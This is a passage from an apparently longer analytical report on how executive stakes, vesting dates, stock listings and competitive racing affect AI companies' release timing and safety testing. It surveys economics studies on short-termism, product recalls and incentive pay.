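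A coming stock-market listing can encourage or discourage an early release, depending on how quickly failures show. If the listing is six months away and a failure would take a year to show, an early release helps the company list at a good price. If failures usually show within weeks, an early release puts that price at risk, so even an owner who plans to sell has a reason to test the model properly. In Stein's account, the threat of a takeover also makes managers focus more on the short term, because a successful bid can force them to sell at the market price. Founders who control most of the votes are less exposed to this threat.

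### A rival about to release

The example so far assumes that the delay costs $6 billion whatever competitors do. If a rival is about to launch a similar model, customers may switch to it and the cost may rise to $12 billion. At that cost, the long-term shareholder who would have waited now prefers to release, because waiting saves only $8 billion in expected failure costs. An executive with no shares may decide the same way, since a company that falls behind can lose staff, investors and influence as well as sales. The public's interest hasn't changed much, because the delay still saves outsiders $40 billion if each model can fail on its own and harm different people.

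*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to another. A team with an enmity of 0 is content for another to succeed, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

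A team that trims its safety slightly gains a better chance of winning, worth s × e / μ per unit of safety, and adds to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n equal teams. When no team knows how capable it or the others are, these balance at:

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which AI teams can improve their chance of finishing first by taking fewer safety precautions. Each team chooses a safety level from zero to one, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Enmity measures how much a team dislikes a rival's winning, and at full enmity a rival's win is as bad as a disaster. Suppose no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, and capability varies over the same range as safety (μ = 1). Two teams with full enmity then each choose a safety level of one half,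 so the chance of disaster is 50%. With four teams, it is 75%. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose full safety.

The model doesn't include share ownership, but a stake would naturally enter through enmity (e), because an owner loses money when a rival wins. Taking the shares away would lower e only to the extent that the enmity was about money. An executive who thinks a rival's victory would be a catastrophe for the world has an e of 1 even without owning shares.

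Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If both teams in the example can see each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks. AI companies know a good deal about the models their rivals have released but less about those still in testing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this gap by assuming that new capabilities become visible to rivals, and bring profit and risk, only after a delay.

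*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in a race of this kind chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. Falling behind drove participants toward unsafe development. Because the game rewarded faster development, it cannot show how people would behave if they gained nothing by winning.

### When everyone shares the disaster

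A disaster that would ruin every competitor might be expected to slow them all down. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it need not. Two players each decide whether to release first. The prize is V, the cost of release is I, the chance that the system is safe is p, the follower's share of the prize is S, and a disaster costs each player D:

leader's payoff = (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

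follower's payoff = SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected disaster term appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2S)pV exceeds I, however large D is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which players release even though they expect to lose by doing so.

The result depends on assuming that if one player holds back, the other releases at the same moment with the same risk, so waiting makes nobody safer. Other models allow restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that two firms can keep racing when the risk is low but not when it is high. Tan's two proposed remedies are legal liability, which would make an unsafe release more costly for the player responsible, and sharing the prize, which would leave less to gain by being first. If the prize is split equally,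 S is one half and leading brings no advantage.

Tan also considers a leader who believes that their own company is safer than its rival. Suppose an executive with no stake thinks that releasing now has a 10% chance of doing $500 billion of harm, that the rival's model has a 20% chance of doing the same, and that only the first release matters. Going first then appears to prevent $50 billion of expected harm. Tan calls this apparent benefit the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the feared disaster, so the executives most worried about AI may be the most eager to release first. Releasing first for this reason helps the public only if the executive's company really is safer, and the leaders of two rival companies can each believe that theirs is.

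Gan modelled three laboratories deciding how much of their computing power to devote to more capable models. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every field. This period lasts 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint value. Under that rule, the industry would accept another month's delay for a fall of 0.25 percentage points in cumulative risk, while each racing laboratory would require an industry-wide fall of 8.3 points. If a three-month delay by all three cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 2%, the benefit would be about 2.8 points a month by Gan's measure, so the industry as a whole should accept the delay, but no single laboratory would.

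Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and worked out how much the laboratories would have to gain from a head start to choose that speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, not how strong it is. It also gives little reason to expect that smaller stakes would slow the race. Each laboratory picks the speed that maximises its own value, and an executive who holds shares and thinks only of money would prefer the same speed, whatever the size of the stake.

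Racing is not always bad for the public. Zhang and colleagues modelled two developers who decide each month whether to release a new model, assuming no risk of accidents. When a release costs between 0.4% and 0.8% of annual revenue, each developer releases four to six times a year, one or two months after its rival. A planner who also counted the benefits to users would release even more often. In their sales data, the leading developer, Anthropic, typically released a frontier model one week after a rival did. Comparable models appeared more than once a fortnight on average, so that gap could easily be chance rather than a direct response.

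A company can also release a model to some people before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a laboratory whose new AI model can both find and exploit flaws in software. If everyone gets it at once, attackers have the advantage, because defenders must test and distribute each repair. Early access gives defenders a head start, and in the paper's analysis it was the best choice for both them and the laboratory. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release. The laboratory in the paper counts defenders' welfare as part of its own payoff, which a company interested only in profit would not do.

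Selling early access could still appeal to such a company. If it brought in $3 billion during the three-month delay, and the limited release caused no failures of its own, waiting would cost $3 billion instead of $6 billion. The long-term shareholder who faced a $50 billion failure would then prefer to wait, because waiting would save $4 billion in expected losses. The shareholder who planned to sell before a failure could become apparent would still lose $3 billion by waiting.

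## Field studies of executives near vesting dates and stock-market listings

If executives who expect to sell shares soon care more about the current share price, their companies should behave differently around the dates when they can sell. Economists have looked for such differences in the records of thousands of companies in other industries. Boards do not assign pay at random, which makes it hard to tell whether pay caused a difference. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, points out that even if pay does lead an executive to cut investment, the cut may have been good for the company.

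### Why a vesting date is a better test than a stake

If chief executives with large stakes spend more on research, the stakes may be the reason, but so may private information about the company's prospects. An executive who knows that the company has excellent projects will want both to keep more shares and to spend more, and one with bad news will want to sell and cut back. The board may also grant more shares when it expects good years ahead. Recorded share sales have the same problem, and some are also unplanned. An executive who sells shares to pay for a sudden divorce can't have been preparing for the sale the quarter before.

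These objections apply much less to vesting dates. Most grants take three to five years to vest in full, and a board is unlikely to predict that far ahead which quarter will be short of good projects. Executives tend to sell when shares vest, both to spread their risk and to pay the tax due. Newly vested shares also let them sell without dropping below the minimum holding that many companies require. The test therefore measures the effect of a short horizon and provides little evidence about the effect of ownership itself.

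### Investment in the quarter when shares vest

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, studied 26,724 quarterly observations of chief executives at listed American companies from 2006 to 2010. On average, $785,000 of shares and options vested in a quarter, but nothing vested in 62% of quarters. They compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies could not produce the result.

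When more equity vested, spending on research and equipment fell relative to the quarter before. A one-standard-deviation rise in vesting equity was associated with a fall in annual investment of 0.2% of the company's assets. That is 11% of the average investment rate, or $1.8 million a year at the median company. The same rise was associated with an extra $140,000 of share sales by the chief executive in that quarter.

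The executives may have sacrificed good projects to lift the share price. But they may instead have cut waste that they would otherwise have tolerated, or boards may have arranged for shares to vest when good projects ran out. Edmans and colleagues could see how much a company invested but not whether the money was well spent, so they had to separate these explanations indirectly:

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
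|---|---|---|
| Count only equity granted at least two years earlier | Investment still fell | Boards' timing is an unlikely cause |
| Look for lower costs or faster sales growth | No significant change | Executives were not trimming waste generally |
| Compare companies with high and low institutional ownership | The fall was clear only where institutions owned less | Informed shareholders discourage the cuts |
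| Follow investment over the next three quarters | It partly recovered, though not on every measure | Executives postponed some projects they thought worthwhile |

Together, the tests support sacrifice more than the other explanations, but they are not conclusive. A partial recovery also means that some of the harm was delay, which may hurt a company in a fast-moving market much more than a cement maker.

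The executives' personal gains were surprisingly small. Companies were more likely to issue upbeat earnings forecasts in quarters when more equity vested, and such a forecast raised the share price by an average of 2.5% relative to the market. Chief executives sold an average of $958,414 of equity in the following 20 trading days, so Edmans and colleagues estimated the gain at about $24,000. Other ways of talking up the shares may have added to it. Still, if a gain this small can shift a wealthy executive's decisions, the argument that rich people no longer respond to money looks weaker than it did in theory. Another possible explanation is that something besides money motivated the executives, such as the wish to be seen beating a forecast.

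The average chief executive also held $5.7 million in equity that had not yet vested, so badly damaging the company for the sake of $785,000 would have been foolish. This helps explain why the cuts were modest. The amount of unvested equity had no significant link with investment, and the amount of vested equity had at most a weak one. These two results are hard to interpret because executives choose how much vested equity to keep, but they show that a study of stake size alone could easily miss an effect that appears around the date of a sale.

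### An accounting rule that released options early

A change in American accounting rules provided a cleaner test. FAS 123-R required companies to record stock options as an expense, including options granted years earlier that had not yet vested. A company could avoid the charge on those older options by letting them vest immediately. Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied 723 companies that did so. These boards shortened their executives' horizons to improve the accounts, regardless of their own views on future investment.

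The deadline depended on the company's financial year. Companies with a December year-end had to act by the end of 2005, while those with a March year-end could wait until March 2006. Most had chosen their year-ends long before, so otherwise similar companies fell into the early and late groups almost at random. If early vesting causes cuts, the first group should cut in 2005 and the second in 2006.

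The median company that let its options vest early reduced investment by $14 million, and the cuts were larger where the chief executive's horizon had shortened more. Afterwards these companies reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a time. Over the following year their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares. The cut was far larger than the $1.8 million in the vesting study, but the change in incentives was also larger. Early vesting removed 78% of the incentive that chief executives had from unvested equity, while an ordinary vesting date removes only part of it.

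In a draft of the study, Ladika and Sautner (2014) acknowledged that the result applies to companies willing to let options vest early and gives no information about those that would never have done so. In *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015) calculated that early vesting also let a departing chief executive keep an additional $1.5 million, and found that voluntary departures rose from 6% to 19%. Executives who were about to leave may therefore have made some of the cuts, and they would care less about the company's future even if they had no shares to sell.

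Shareholders do not seem to have welcomed early vesting. Choudhary, Rajgopal and Venkatachalam (2009), in *Accelerated Vesting of Employee Stock Options in Anticipation of FAS 123-R*, found that share prices fell around its announcement. Investors may have expected executives to make worse decisions, or taken the announcement as a sign of other trouble. In the 2014 draft, the companies also lagged the stock market over the next two years, which makes it less likely that their executives were merely cutting waste.

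### Bringing good news forward

Moving an announcement by a few weeks is easier than cutting a research budget, which takes effort and carries risk. In *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018) examined 337,547 news items. They separated news whose date an executive can choose, such as product launches, new clients and conferences, from news with a fixed date, such as annual meetings.

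"Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months" used vesting months to predict when a chief executive would sell shares. In those months, companies released 0.57 more items of discretionary news (news whose release they could time) than average, a 20% increase that came from good news. Non-discretionary news did not increase. Companies released less news in the months just before and after a vesting month, which suggests that executives delayed some news and brought other news forward. A discretionary item released in a vesting month raised the share price by 0.4% over 16 days, but part of that gain had disappeared after 31 days. When the news came within 30 days of a vesting date, the chief executive typically made their first sale five days after the news.

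This evidence on the timing of news is the closest any of these studies comes to product timelines, but news and release dates may differ because a company can announce a product before it is ready or delay announcing a finished one. Edmans and colleagues estimated the gain to an average chief executive at $21,040 a year and did not claim to have found a serious conflict with shareholders. They also cite a study by Cohn, Gurun and Moussawi, in which investors reacted less favorably to product and client announcements by executives with more short-term concerns. That is consistent with executives making announcements with little substance to raise the share price, though investors' reactions measure product quality only indirectly.

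In *Duration of Executive Compensation*, Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2014) measured pay duration, which is roughly the average time until all of an executive's pay vests, weighted by value. Someone with $1 million in salary and $3 million in shares that vest after four years has a pay duration of three years. They found that companies with longer durations had more growth opportunities and did more research. These companies also made less use of accruals that raise earnings, which are accounting entries that record income before the cash arrives or delay recording costs.

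The study of pay duration is weaker evidence than the vesting studies. A drug company with ten-year projects has good reason to pay its executives over a long period, so long projects may lead to long pay periods rather than the reverse. Pay duration also depends on the current year's grants, which the board makes with that year's prospects in mind. The study is more useful as a description of how boards behave, since they appear to know that quickly vesting shares are a bad match for long projects.

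### What changes after a listing

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. Companies often go public just after a breakthrough, when their next inventions are likely to be less impressive anyway, so comparing the years before and after a listing would make that decline look like an effect of the stock market.

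Companies that file to list their shares can still choose to withdraw, so Bernstein used movements in the technology-heavy NASDAQ index to separate the effect of listing from the reasons for it. After filing, a company spends some weeks marketing its shares to investors. If the NASDAQ falls during those weeks, the company is more likely to call off the listing, although the fall has little to do with the quality of its research.

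Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) reported that the quality of newly listed companies' patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% over five years. It changed little at companies that stayed private. In a draft, Bernstein (2011) found no change in the number of patents, so the newly listed companies were still inventing, but more conventionally. Skilled inventors left, and those who remained produced less influential work. Companies partly offset the loss by hiring new inventors and buying other firms. The acquired firms supplied more than a fifth of the companies' patents in the five years after listing.

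It is hard to say how much the chief executive's stake contributed to this. A listing also brings in cash and public scrutiny, and it lets inventors sell shares. Bernstein could not rule out that inventors lost their drive once they were rich. But in the draft, the decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from shareholders. That suggests market pressure on managers was at least part of the cause, and such pressure would not depend on what the managers own.

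*The Effects of Going Public on Firm Profitability and Commercialization Strategy* (Larrain, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar method to 3,467 attempted listings in 16 European countries, 430 of which were withdrawn. Listing raised profitability by nearly one standard deviation, or very roughly 24 cents of operating profit a year for each euro of assets. Listed companies also sold more per employee and expanded into more countries. Their exploratory patents, which draw mainly on knowledge new to the company, fell sharply, while patents that built on their earlier work rose slightly.

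An effect this large calls for caution, especially because it depends on the method. In a plain comparison, profitability fell by about the same amount whether or not companies completed their listings. The gain appeared only when Larrain and colleagues focused on companies for which a rise or fall in the market had decided whether they listed. They interpret the gain as a shift from exploring to selling, which may be what investors want. They give the example of Uber, which sold its self-driving car unit in 2020 while trying to become profitable as a listed company.

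Gao, Hsu and Li (2018), in *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, found the same contrast in patents from 1997 to 2008, with listed companies relying more on existing knowledge and private companies exploring more widely. Gao and colleagues considered several explanations, including company age and executives' appetite for risk, and judged the shorter horizons of stock-market investors to be an important one.

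### The dispute over short-termism

Whether listed companies invest too little overall is much less clear. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist matched listed American companies with similar private ones and found that the listed companies invested substantially less. According to NYU Stern's summary of a working-paper version, listed companies invested 4% of their assets a year and private ones nearly 10%. The private companies were also 3.4 times as responsive to changes in investment opportunities. According to Asker and Ljungqvist's *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*, the data covered about 300,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011.

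The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, as the theory of short horizons predicts. But these companies did not become listed or private by chance. Asker and colleagues had to assume that owners of closely held private companies face less pressure for quick results, and that listed and private companies matched on size and industry did not differ in any other important way.

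Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) found a different pattern in tax records from a representative sample of American corporations. *Investment differences between public and private firms* reports that listed and private companies invested similar amounts in buildings and equipment, but listed companies spent about 50% more on research and development relative to their assets. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), also followed companies that changed status. These companies moved more of their investment into research after listing and reduced it when they went private again.

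These results contradict those of Asker and colleagues but are compatible with Bernstein's. A company can use the money from a listing to expand its research department and then assign it safer projects, so the size of a research budget is weak evidence of how far ahead the company is planning.

Some economists think concerns about corporate short-termism are overstated. Critics have accused American companies of it for decades, and Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago argues that if they were right, underinvestment should have reduced profits by now. Profits have stayed high. In *Short-Termism and Capital Flows*, Jesse Fried and Charles Wang dispute the claim that large companies leave little for investment because they pay out nearly all their profits in dividends and share buybacks. They argue that listed companies also raise large sums by issuing new shares, so the net outflow is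 much smaller, and that investment grew over the same period.

Both arguments concern the economy as a whole, where an effect of 0.2% of assets in some quarters would be very hard to detect. High profits could reflect weak competition as well as wise investment. Kaplan, Fried and Wang give good reason to doubt that stock markets lead companies to spend too little on research, but a chief executive may still postpone a project in the quarter before a share sale.

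There is also evidence that shareholders value patience when they can recognise it. Edmans and colleagues cite work by Flammer and Bansal on shareholder proposals to make executives' incentives longer-term, which found that long-run performance improved where the proposals narrowly passed, compared with where they narrowly failed. However, Bhojraj and co-authors found that when companies beat forecasts by cutting discretionary spending, their share prices rose but later fell back. This suggests that investors can be misled for long enough to benefit an executive who is selling shares.

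### From other industries to AI

The main result of the vesting studies, that executives cut research to raise short-term earnings, probably does not apply directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, because their investors have funded years of losses and are unlikely to be impressed by such cuts. The underlying motive may still apply, since an executive about to sell shares could gain by launching a product earlier or shortening the testing before its launch. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured how long companies tested products before releasing them.

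Two findings support the view that research itself would be safe from cuts. In the vesting study, the cuts were clear at larger and older companies but generally insignificant at smaller and younger ones, which tend to have better uses for their money. AI companies are young but no longer small, so they fit neither group neatly. In the 2014 draft of the early-vesting study, cuts occurred only in industries with little competition, perhaps because a company that stops investing in a competitive market soon suffers for it. A frontier developer that cut its research deeply would quickly fall behind. Competition protects safety testing much less, because customers notice a weak model sooner than inadequate testing.

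Sale dates are also less informative while an AI company is private, because a board that decides when executives may sell can pick a date just after a successful launch. A cluster of launches before such sales would therefore be weak evidence that executives timed the launches around the sales. The end of a lock-up would be a better test, because the company sets that date before it knows how its next models will turn out. Researchers could check whether launches cluster before it and whether testing periods shrink. But with only a handful of companies and one such date for each, chance could easily produce or hide a pattern.

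The end of a lock-up can also free a larger part of an executive's holdings than an ordinary vesting date. The average executive in the vesting study still had about seven dollars locked away for every dollar vesting that quarter, which was a reason not to harm the company. A founder whose shares vested long ago may become free to sell nearly all of them at once. The sudden release of options in 2005 is a closer comparison, and it came with larger cuts than ordinary vesting did. Founders often keep most of their shares, sometimes to protect their votes, but Anthropic's founders would have less need to, because they hold their joint voting power through a separate share.

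Going public may change an AI company less than it changed the companies in Bernstein's sample. The comparison between listed and private companies depends on private owners being able to wait for returns, but a company that repeatedly raises billions from outside investors already has to persuade them that it is growing. If the earlier pattern held, an AI company might spend more on research after listing but favour work that leads to products soon. Safety research with a distant or uncertain payoff would then be at risk even if the total budget grew. The company could also lose its most experienced safety researchers, who could sell their shares and leave.

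## Studies of executive pay, product safety and long-term research

The vesting studies measured investment and news releases, which don't show whether anyone was hurt. Other researchers have compared executives' pay with product recalls, workplace injuries and pollution, which are closer to the harm that critics of AI companies fear. None of these studies concerns an AI company.

### Options and product recalls

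*Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) followed 386 chief executives of listed companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, from 2004 to 2011. It compared the share of each executive's pay that came as options over two years with the company's recalls in the following year. Companies that paid a larger share in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more of them. Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) quotes a press report that raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%. If that increase is relative, a 10% chance of a recall would become 13.5%.

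The researchers argue that options make executives favour boldness over thoroughness, which leads to mistakes in design and production. But boards choose how to pay executives, and the board of a company planning many new products may grant more options to encourage risk-taking. That company may also have more recalls because new products fail more often. Measuring pay before the recalls rules out that the recalls changed the pay, but the plan to launch many new products could still have led to both.

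Options had less effect on long-serving executives. Gilroy (2015), in a summary for the researchers' university, reports that founders were "more or less immune". Adam Wowak suggests that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. Another possibility is that founders already own so many shares that a year's options make little difference to them. Neither explanation implies that founders' companies had fewer recalls. Founders run several frontier AI companies, so the result may be more relevant to the hired executives who succeed them.

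The study did not test plain shares, which can have the opposite effect. Suppose a share trades at $100. Under a cautious plan, it is equally likely to end the year at $90 or $110, and under a risky plan, at $50 or $150. The share is worth $100 on average either way, so a shareholder who dislikes risk prefers the cautious plan. An option to buy at $100 is worth $5 on average under the cautious plan and $25 under the risky one.

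Recalls are also a poor proxy for rare, very large harms. If all 386 executives had served for the full eight years, the sample would cover 3,088 years of company history. An accident with a yearly probability of one in 1,000 would happen about three times in that period, too few to reveal a link with pay. A company can often withdraw a faulty product before it hurts many people, but withdrawing an AI model does not undo an attack it has already helped someone carry out.

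### Violations and injuries at work

*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* distinguishes the effect of options from that of plain share ownership. Its main measure, vega, is how much an executive's holdings gain in value when the share price becomes more volatile. Vega is high for options and almost zero for plain shares. The study counts official penalties for breaches of safety and labour law at 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018. A one-standard-deviation rise in vega was associated with 6.7% more violations, or about one extra violation every 37 years at the average company, which had 0.406 violations a year.

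The study also used the accounting rule that made companies record options as an expense. Companies granted fewer options after 2005, and violations fell. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but the rule also changed executives' incentives in another way. Ladika and Sautner showed that it led hundreds of companies to let existing options vest early.

The violations seem to have come from cuts in safety spending and from heavier workloads. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found the same two causes in companies under pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts. Missing a forecast even slightly can sharply lower a company's share price. eBay's fell 22% when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent a share below the forecast.

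Caskey and Ozel studied 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces at 868 companies, according to their article *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat their earnings forecast, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. With other factors held constant, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher at the companies that met or just beat the forecast.

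Strong demand probably does not explain this, although factories have more accidents when they run at full capacity. If demand were the cause, companies that comfortably beat their forecasts should also have had high injury rates, and they did not. A more serious limitation is that the study compared companies by their results, not by what their executives owned. An executive with no shares could feel the same pressure to meet a forecast in order to protect a bonus, a job or a reputation.

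Financial pressure can also reduce safety when it comes from lenders, who do not profit from a rising share price. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) found that employee injuries and illnesses became more frequent after companies broke a condition of their loans, which gives lenders more say in how a company is run. The increase was larger where the company was short of money and unions were less active.

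In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel also found that the link between forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were strong, where state rules made injuries more expensive for employers, and where companies had large government contracts, which they may lose if their safety record is poor. Each of these conditions makes an injury more costly or more noticeable to managers. An AI company's large customers could exert similar pressure by refusing to buy from a developer with a poor safety record, though only for harms they can observe.

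### Paying executives to be careful

Boards can also link pay directly to safety. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019), in *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria*, found that the proportion of S&P 500 companies that tied some executive pay to social or environmental goals rose from 12% in 2004 to 37% in 2013. Xcel Energy, for example, based 15% of its 2013 annual bonus on safety and another 20% on environmental goals.

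After companies adopted such goals, their toxic emissions fell by 8.7% and their market value rose by 3.1% relative to their assets. Ratings of how they treated employees and customers did not change significantly, even where the goals were specifically about those groups. The study therefore has better evidence on pollution than on product and workplace safety, which mainly protect customers and employees. Flammer and colleagues had expected a smaller effect for these groups because managers already have business reasons to look after them.

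A board that already planned to cut pollution might tie executive pay to a reduction it expected anyway. To address this problem, Flammer and colleagues used laws in Texas and Nebraska that let directors consider interests besides those of shareholders. The laws made companies incorporated there about 14 percentage points more likely to adopt such pay targets, and the estimated effects of the targets remained similar. However, two states are a narrow basis for a conclusion, and the researchers accept that the laws may have improved companies' social policies directly, regardless of any change in pay.

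These targets usually made up a small part of pay, averaging 4.2% where companies gave a figure, and they had larger effects when they made up a larger part. A $1 million bonus would hardly influence a founder with a $7 billion stake, which gains $70 million when the company's value rises by 1%. It would matter more to hired executives, such as those at Microsoft, whose pay depends partly on security.

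An executive can also meet a safety target without making anything safer. Suppose a board offers a bonus if serious incidents fall from ten a year to five. The executive could pay for better testing, but it would be cheaper to discourage staff from reporting incidents or to classify some as minor. If the target is a score on safety tests, the company can choose easy tests or train its models on similar ones. Because of the multitasking problem, even an executive who doesn't manipulate the target has reason to neglect dangers it leaves out.

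Flammer and colleagues suggest that boards may keep social targets vague because the results are hard to measure. A vague target lets a friendly board pay the bonus whatever happens, but it is also harder to game. *Implicit versus explicit contracting in executive compensation for environmental and social performance* (2024) found that loosely specified schemes did not work for goals that are easy to measure, but could work better than exact targets for goals that are hard to measure, such as community engagement. The safety of an AI model is closer to the hard-to-measure kind, which favours leaving the bonus to the directors' judgement, provided that the directors want a safer company.

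### Pay that disappears if the company fails

Some executives are also owed pensions and deferred pay. As CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) explains, these are usually promises of fixed sums after retirement, with no money set aside to guarantee them. An executive who holds such a promise is like a lender, who is owed no more if the company does very well but may lose the whole sum if it becomes insolvent.

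Cassell, Huang and colleagues found in *CEO Inside Debt Holdings and the Riskiness of Firm Investment* that companies whose chief executives held more debt-like pay, such as pensions and deferred compensation, had steadier share prices, borrowed less and spent less on research. In *Executive compensation and environmental performance*, Benlemlih, Li and Assaf linked such pay to lower emissions and more efficient use of water and energy. Workplace injuries are also less common where chief executives hold more of it. But executives build up pensions as they age, and cautious people may choose to defer more of their pay, so age and temperament could account for part of these differences.

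To offset a large stake, debt-like pay would have to be very large too. In the earlier example, a plan adds $10 billion to the value of a $500 billion company but carries a 1% chance of bankrupting it. An executive with a $7 billion stake gains about $69 million from the plan on average. Cancelling that gain would take a $6.9 billion pension, because a 1% chance of losing it costs the executive $69 million on average. A pension also gives the executive no reason to avoid an accident that hurts outsiders but leaves the company solvent.

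Shareholders may not want an executive whose debt-like pay encourages caution. When American companies first disclosed executives' debt-like holdings in detail in early 2007, share prices fell and bond prices rose at companies where those holdings were large. A board acting for shareholders therefore has little reason to offer much of this pay, even if the public would benefit.

### Patience with failure

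The lower research spending that Cassell and colleagues found suggests a drawback of making executives cautious. Research, including safety research, requires trying things that will probably fail. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asked how to pay someone to do that.

In Manso's model, an employee works for two periods and in each can idle, use a familiar method or try a new one. The familiar method succeeds with a known probability p. The new method has a lower expected probability of success, E, but one success would raise the estimate to q, which is higher than p. Someone who tries the new method can continue with it after a success and return to the familiar one after a failure. If effort costs nothing, trying the new method produces more over the two periods when:

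E > p − p(q − p) / (1 + q − p)

If p is 50% and one success would prove that the new method always works, the threshold is one third. A new method with a 35% chance of success is then worth trying, because the employee can use the result in the second period.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested this case with 30 people who searched for gold on a computer. One mountain yielded 100 nuggets half the time. A second had a 35% chance of yielding 100 nuggets every time and otherwise yielded none. Trying the second mountain, then switching to the first if it is empty, yields 102.5 nuggets on average over two periods, compared with 100 from staying on the first. But a participant who keeps a tenth of the gold gains only a quarter of a nugget by exploring and pays about 0.7 of a nugget more in search costs, so the ordinary profit share discourages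 a search that would produce more gold.

If the participant's pay depends only on the second period, the first period's gold no longer matters to them, so exploring becomes the better choice. In the experiment, 24 of the 30 people explored under this scheme, compared with nine under the ordinary profit share and three on a fixed wage.

The main experiment was more realistic. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe and price. A letter from the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district that worked fairly well, but the best location was a school, which needed a quite different recipe. Ederer and Manso assigned participants at random to five pay schemes:

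| Pay | Participants at the school in the last round |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of profits in all rounds | 40% |
| Half of profits in the last ten rounds only | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends early if profits are low in the first ten | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment if the game ends early | 65% |

The last two figures exclude participants whose game ended early. Participants whose first ten rounds did not count towards their pay also earned the highest average profits for the stand. Those paid a share of profits from the start mostly adjusted the old recipe, and the threat of an early end had a similar effect.

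The participants on a fixed wage are the nearest equivalent to an executive with no stake. They found the school more often than those with an ordinary profit share, although the difference could be due to chance. They also put in less effort, and only 55% kept careful records, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds. A chief executive has many other reasons to work hard, so one with no stake may not put in less effort.

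The participants earned $24 on average for an hour's work selling imaginary lemonade, and their failures harmed no one. At an AI company, a safety research project that leads nowhere wastes money, but a model that fails after its release may hurt people. Pay that doesn't penalize early failure would encourage a company to fund long-shot safety research, as well as exploratory work on more powerful models. It would be dangerous if it also didn't penalize careless releases.

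Manso suggests putting the idea into practice with options that take years to vest, a lower exercise price after a bad start, payments to executives who lose their jobs, and some protection against dismissal. The evidence on protection against dismissal is mixed. Sanyal and Bulan (2010) found that executives with strong protection tended to be short-sighted and to produce many low-quality patents. Innovation was better where executives' wealth depended more on the share price.

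Lerner and Wulf (2007) found that, among companies with a central research organisation, those that gave its head more long-term incentives, such as options and shares that vest later, produced patents that other inventors cited more often. Short-term incentives had no apparent effect. NBER's *Incentives to R&D Directors Improve Corporate R&D Performance* adds that the link appeared where the head had authority over research across the whole company. The incentives may not have caused the additional citations. A company with a promising laboratory may be more willing to offer equity, and a scientist who expects a breakthrough has good reason to ask for it.

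Stock options were associated with better patents in these laboratories and with more recalls at food and drug companies. A greater willingness to take risks could explain both. That willingness is useful when a failed project costs only part of the research budget, but harmful when a faulty product reaches customers. A board can reward a head of research for boldness and a head of safety for caution, but the chief executive decides on both research and releases, and the same options reward risk-taking in both.

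## Studies of status, control and mission as motives

A chief executive who owns no shares still has a reputation to build, a position to keep and, usually, some belief in what the company is doing. These motives can also push an executive toward early release, unless they are weak or favour caution. Economists have theories about all three, and some evidence of what executives will give up for them.

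### Reasons to work without a stake

Economists call a manager's wish to look capable to future employers "career concerns." In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, Holmström (1999) imagined a manager with no shares or bonus, whose employer pays each year's wage in advance. Nobody knows exactly how talented the manager is, so employers judge from past results and pay what they expect the manager to produce. A good year therefore raises later wages.

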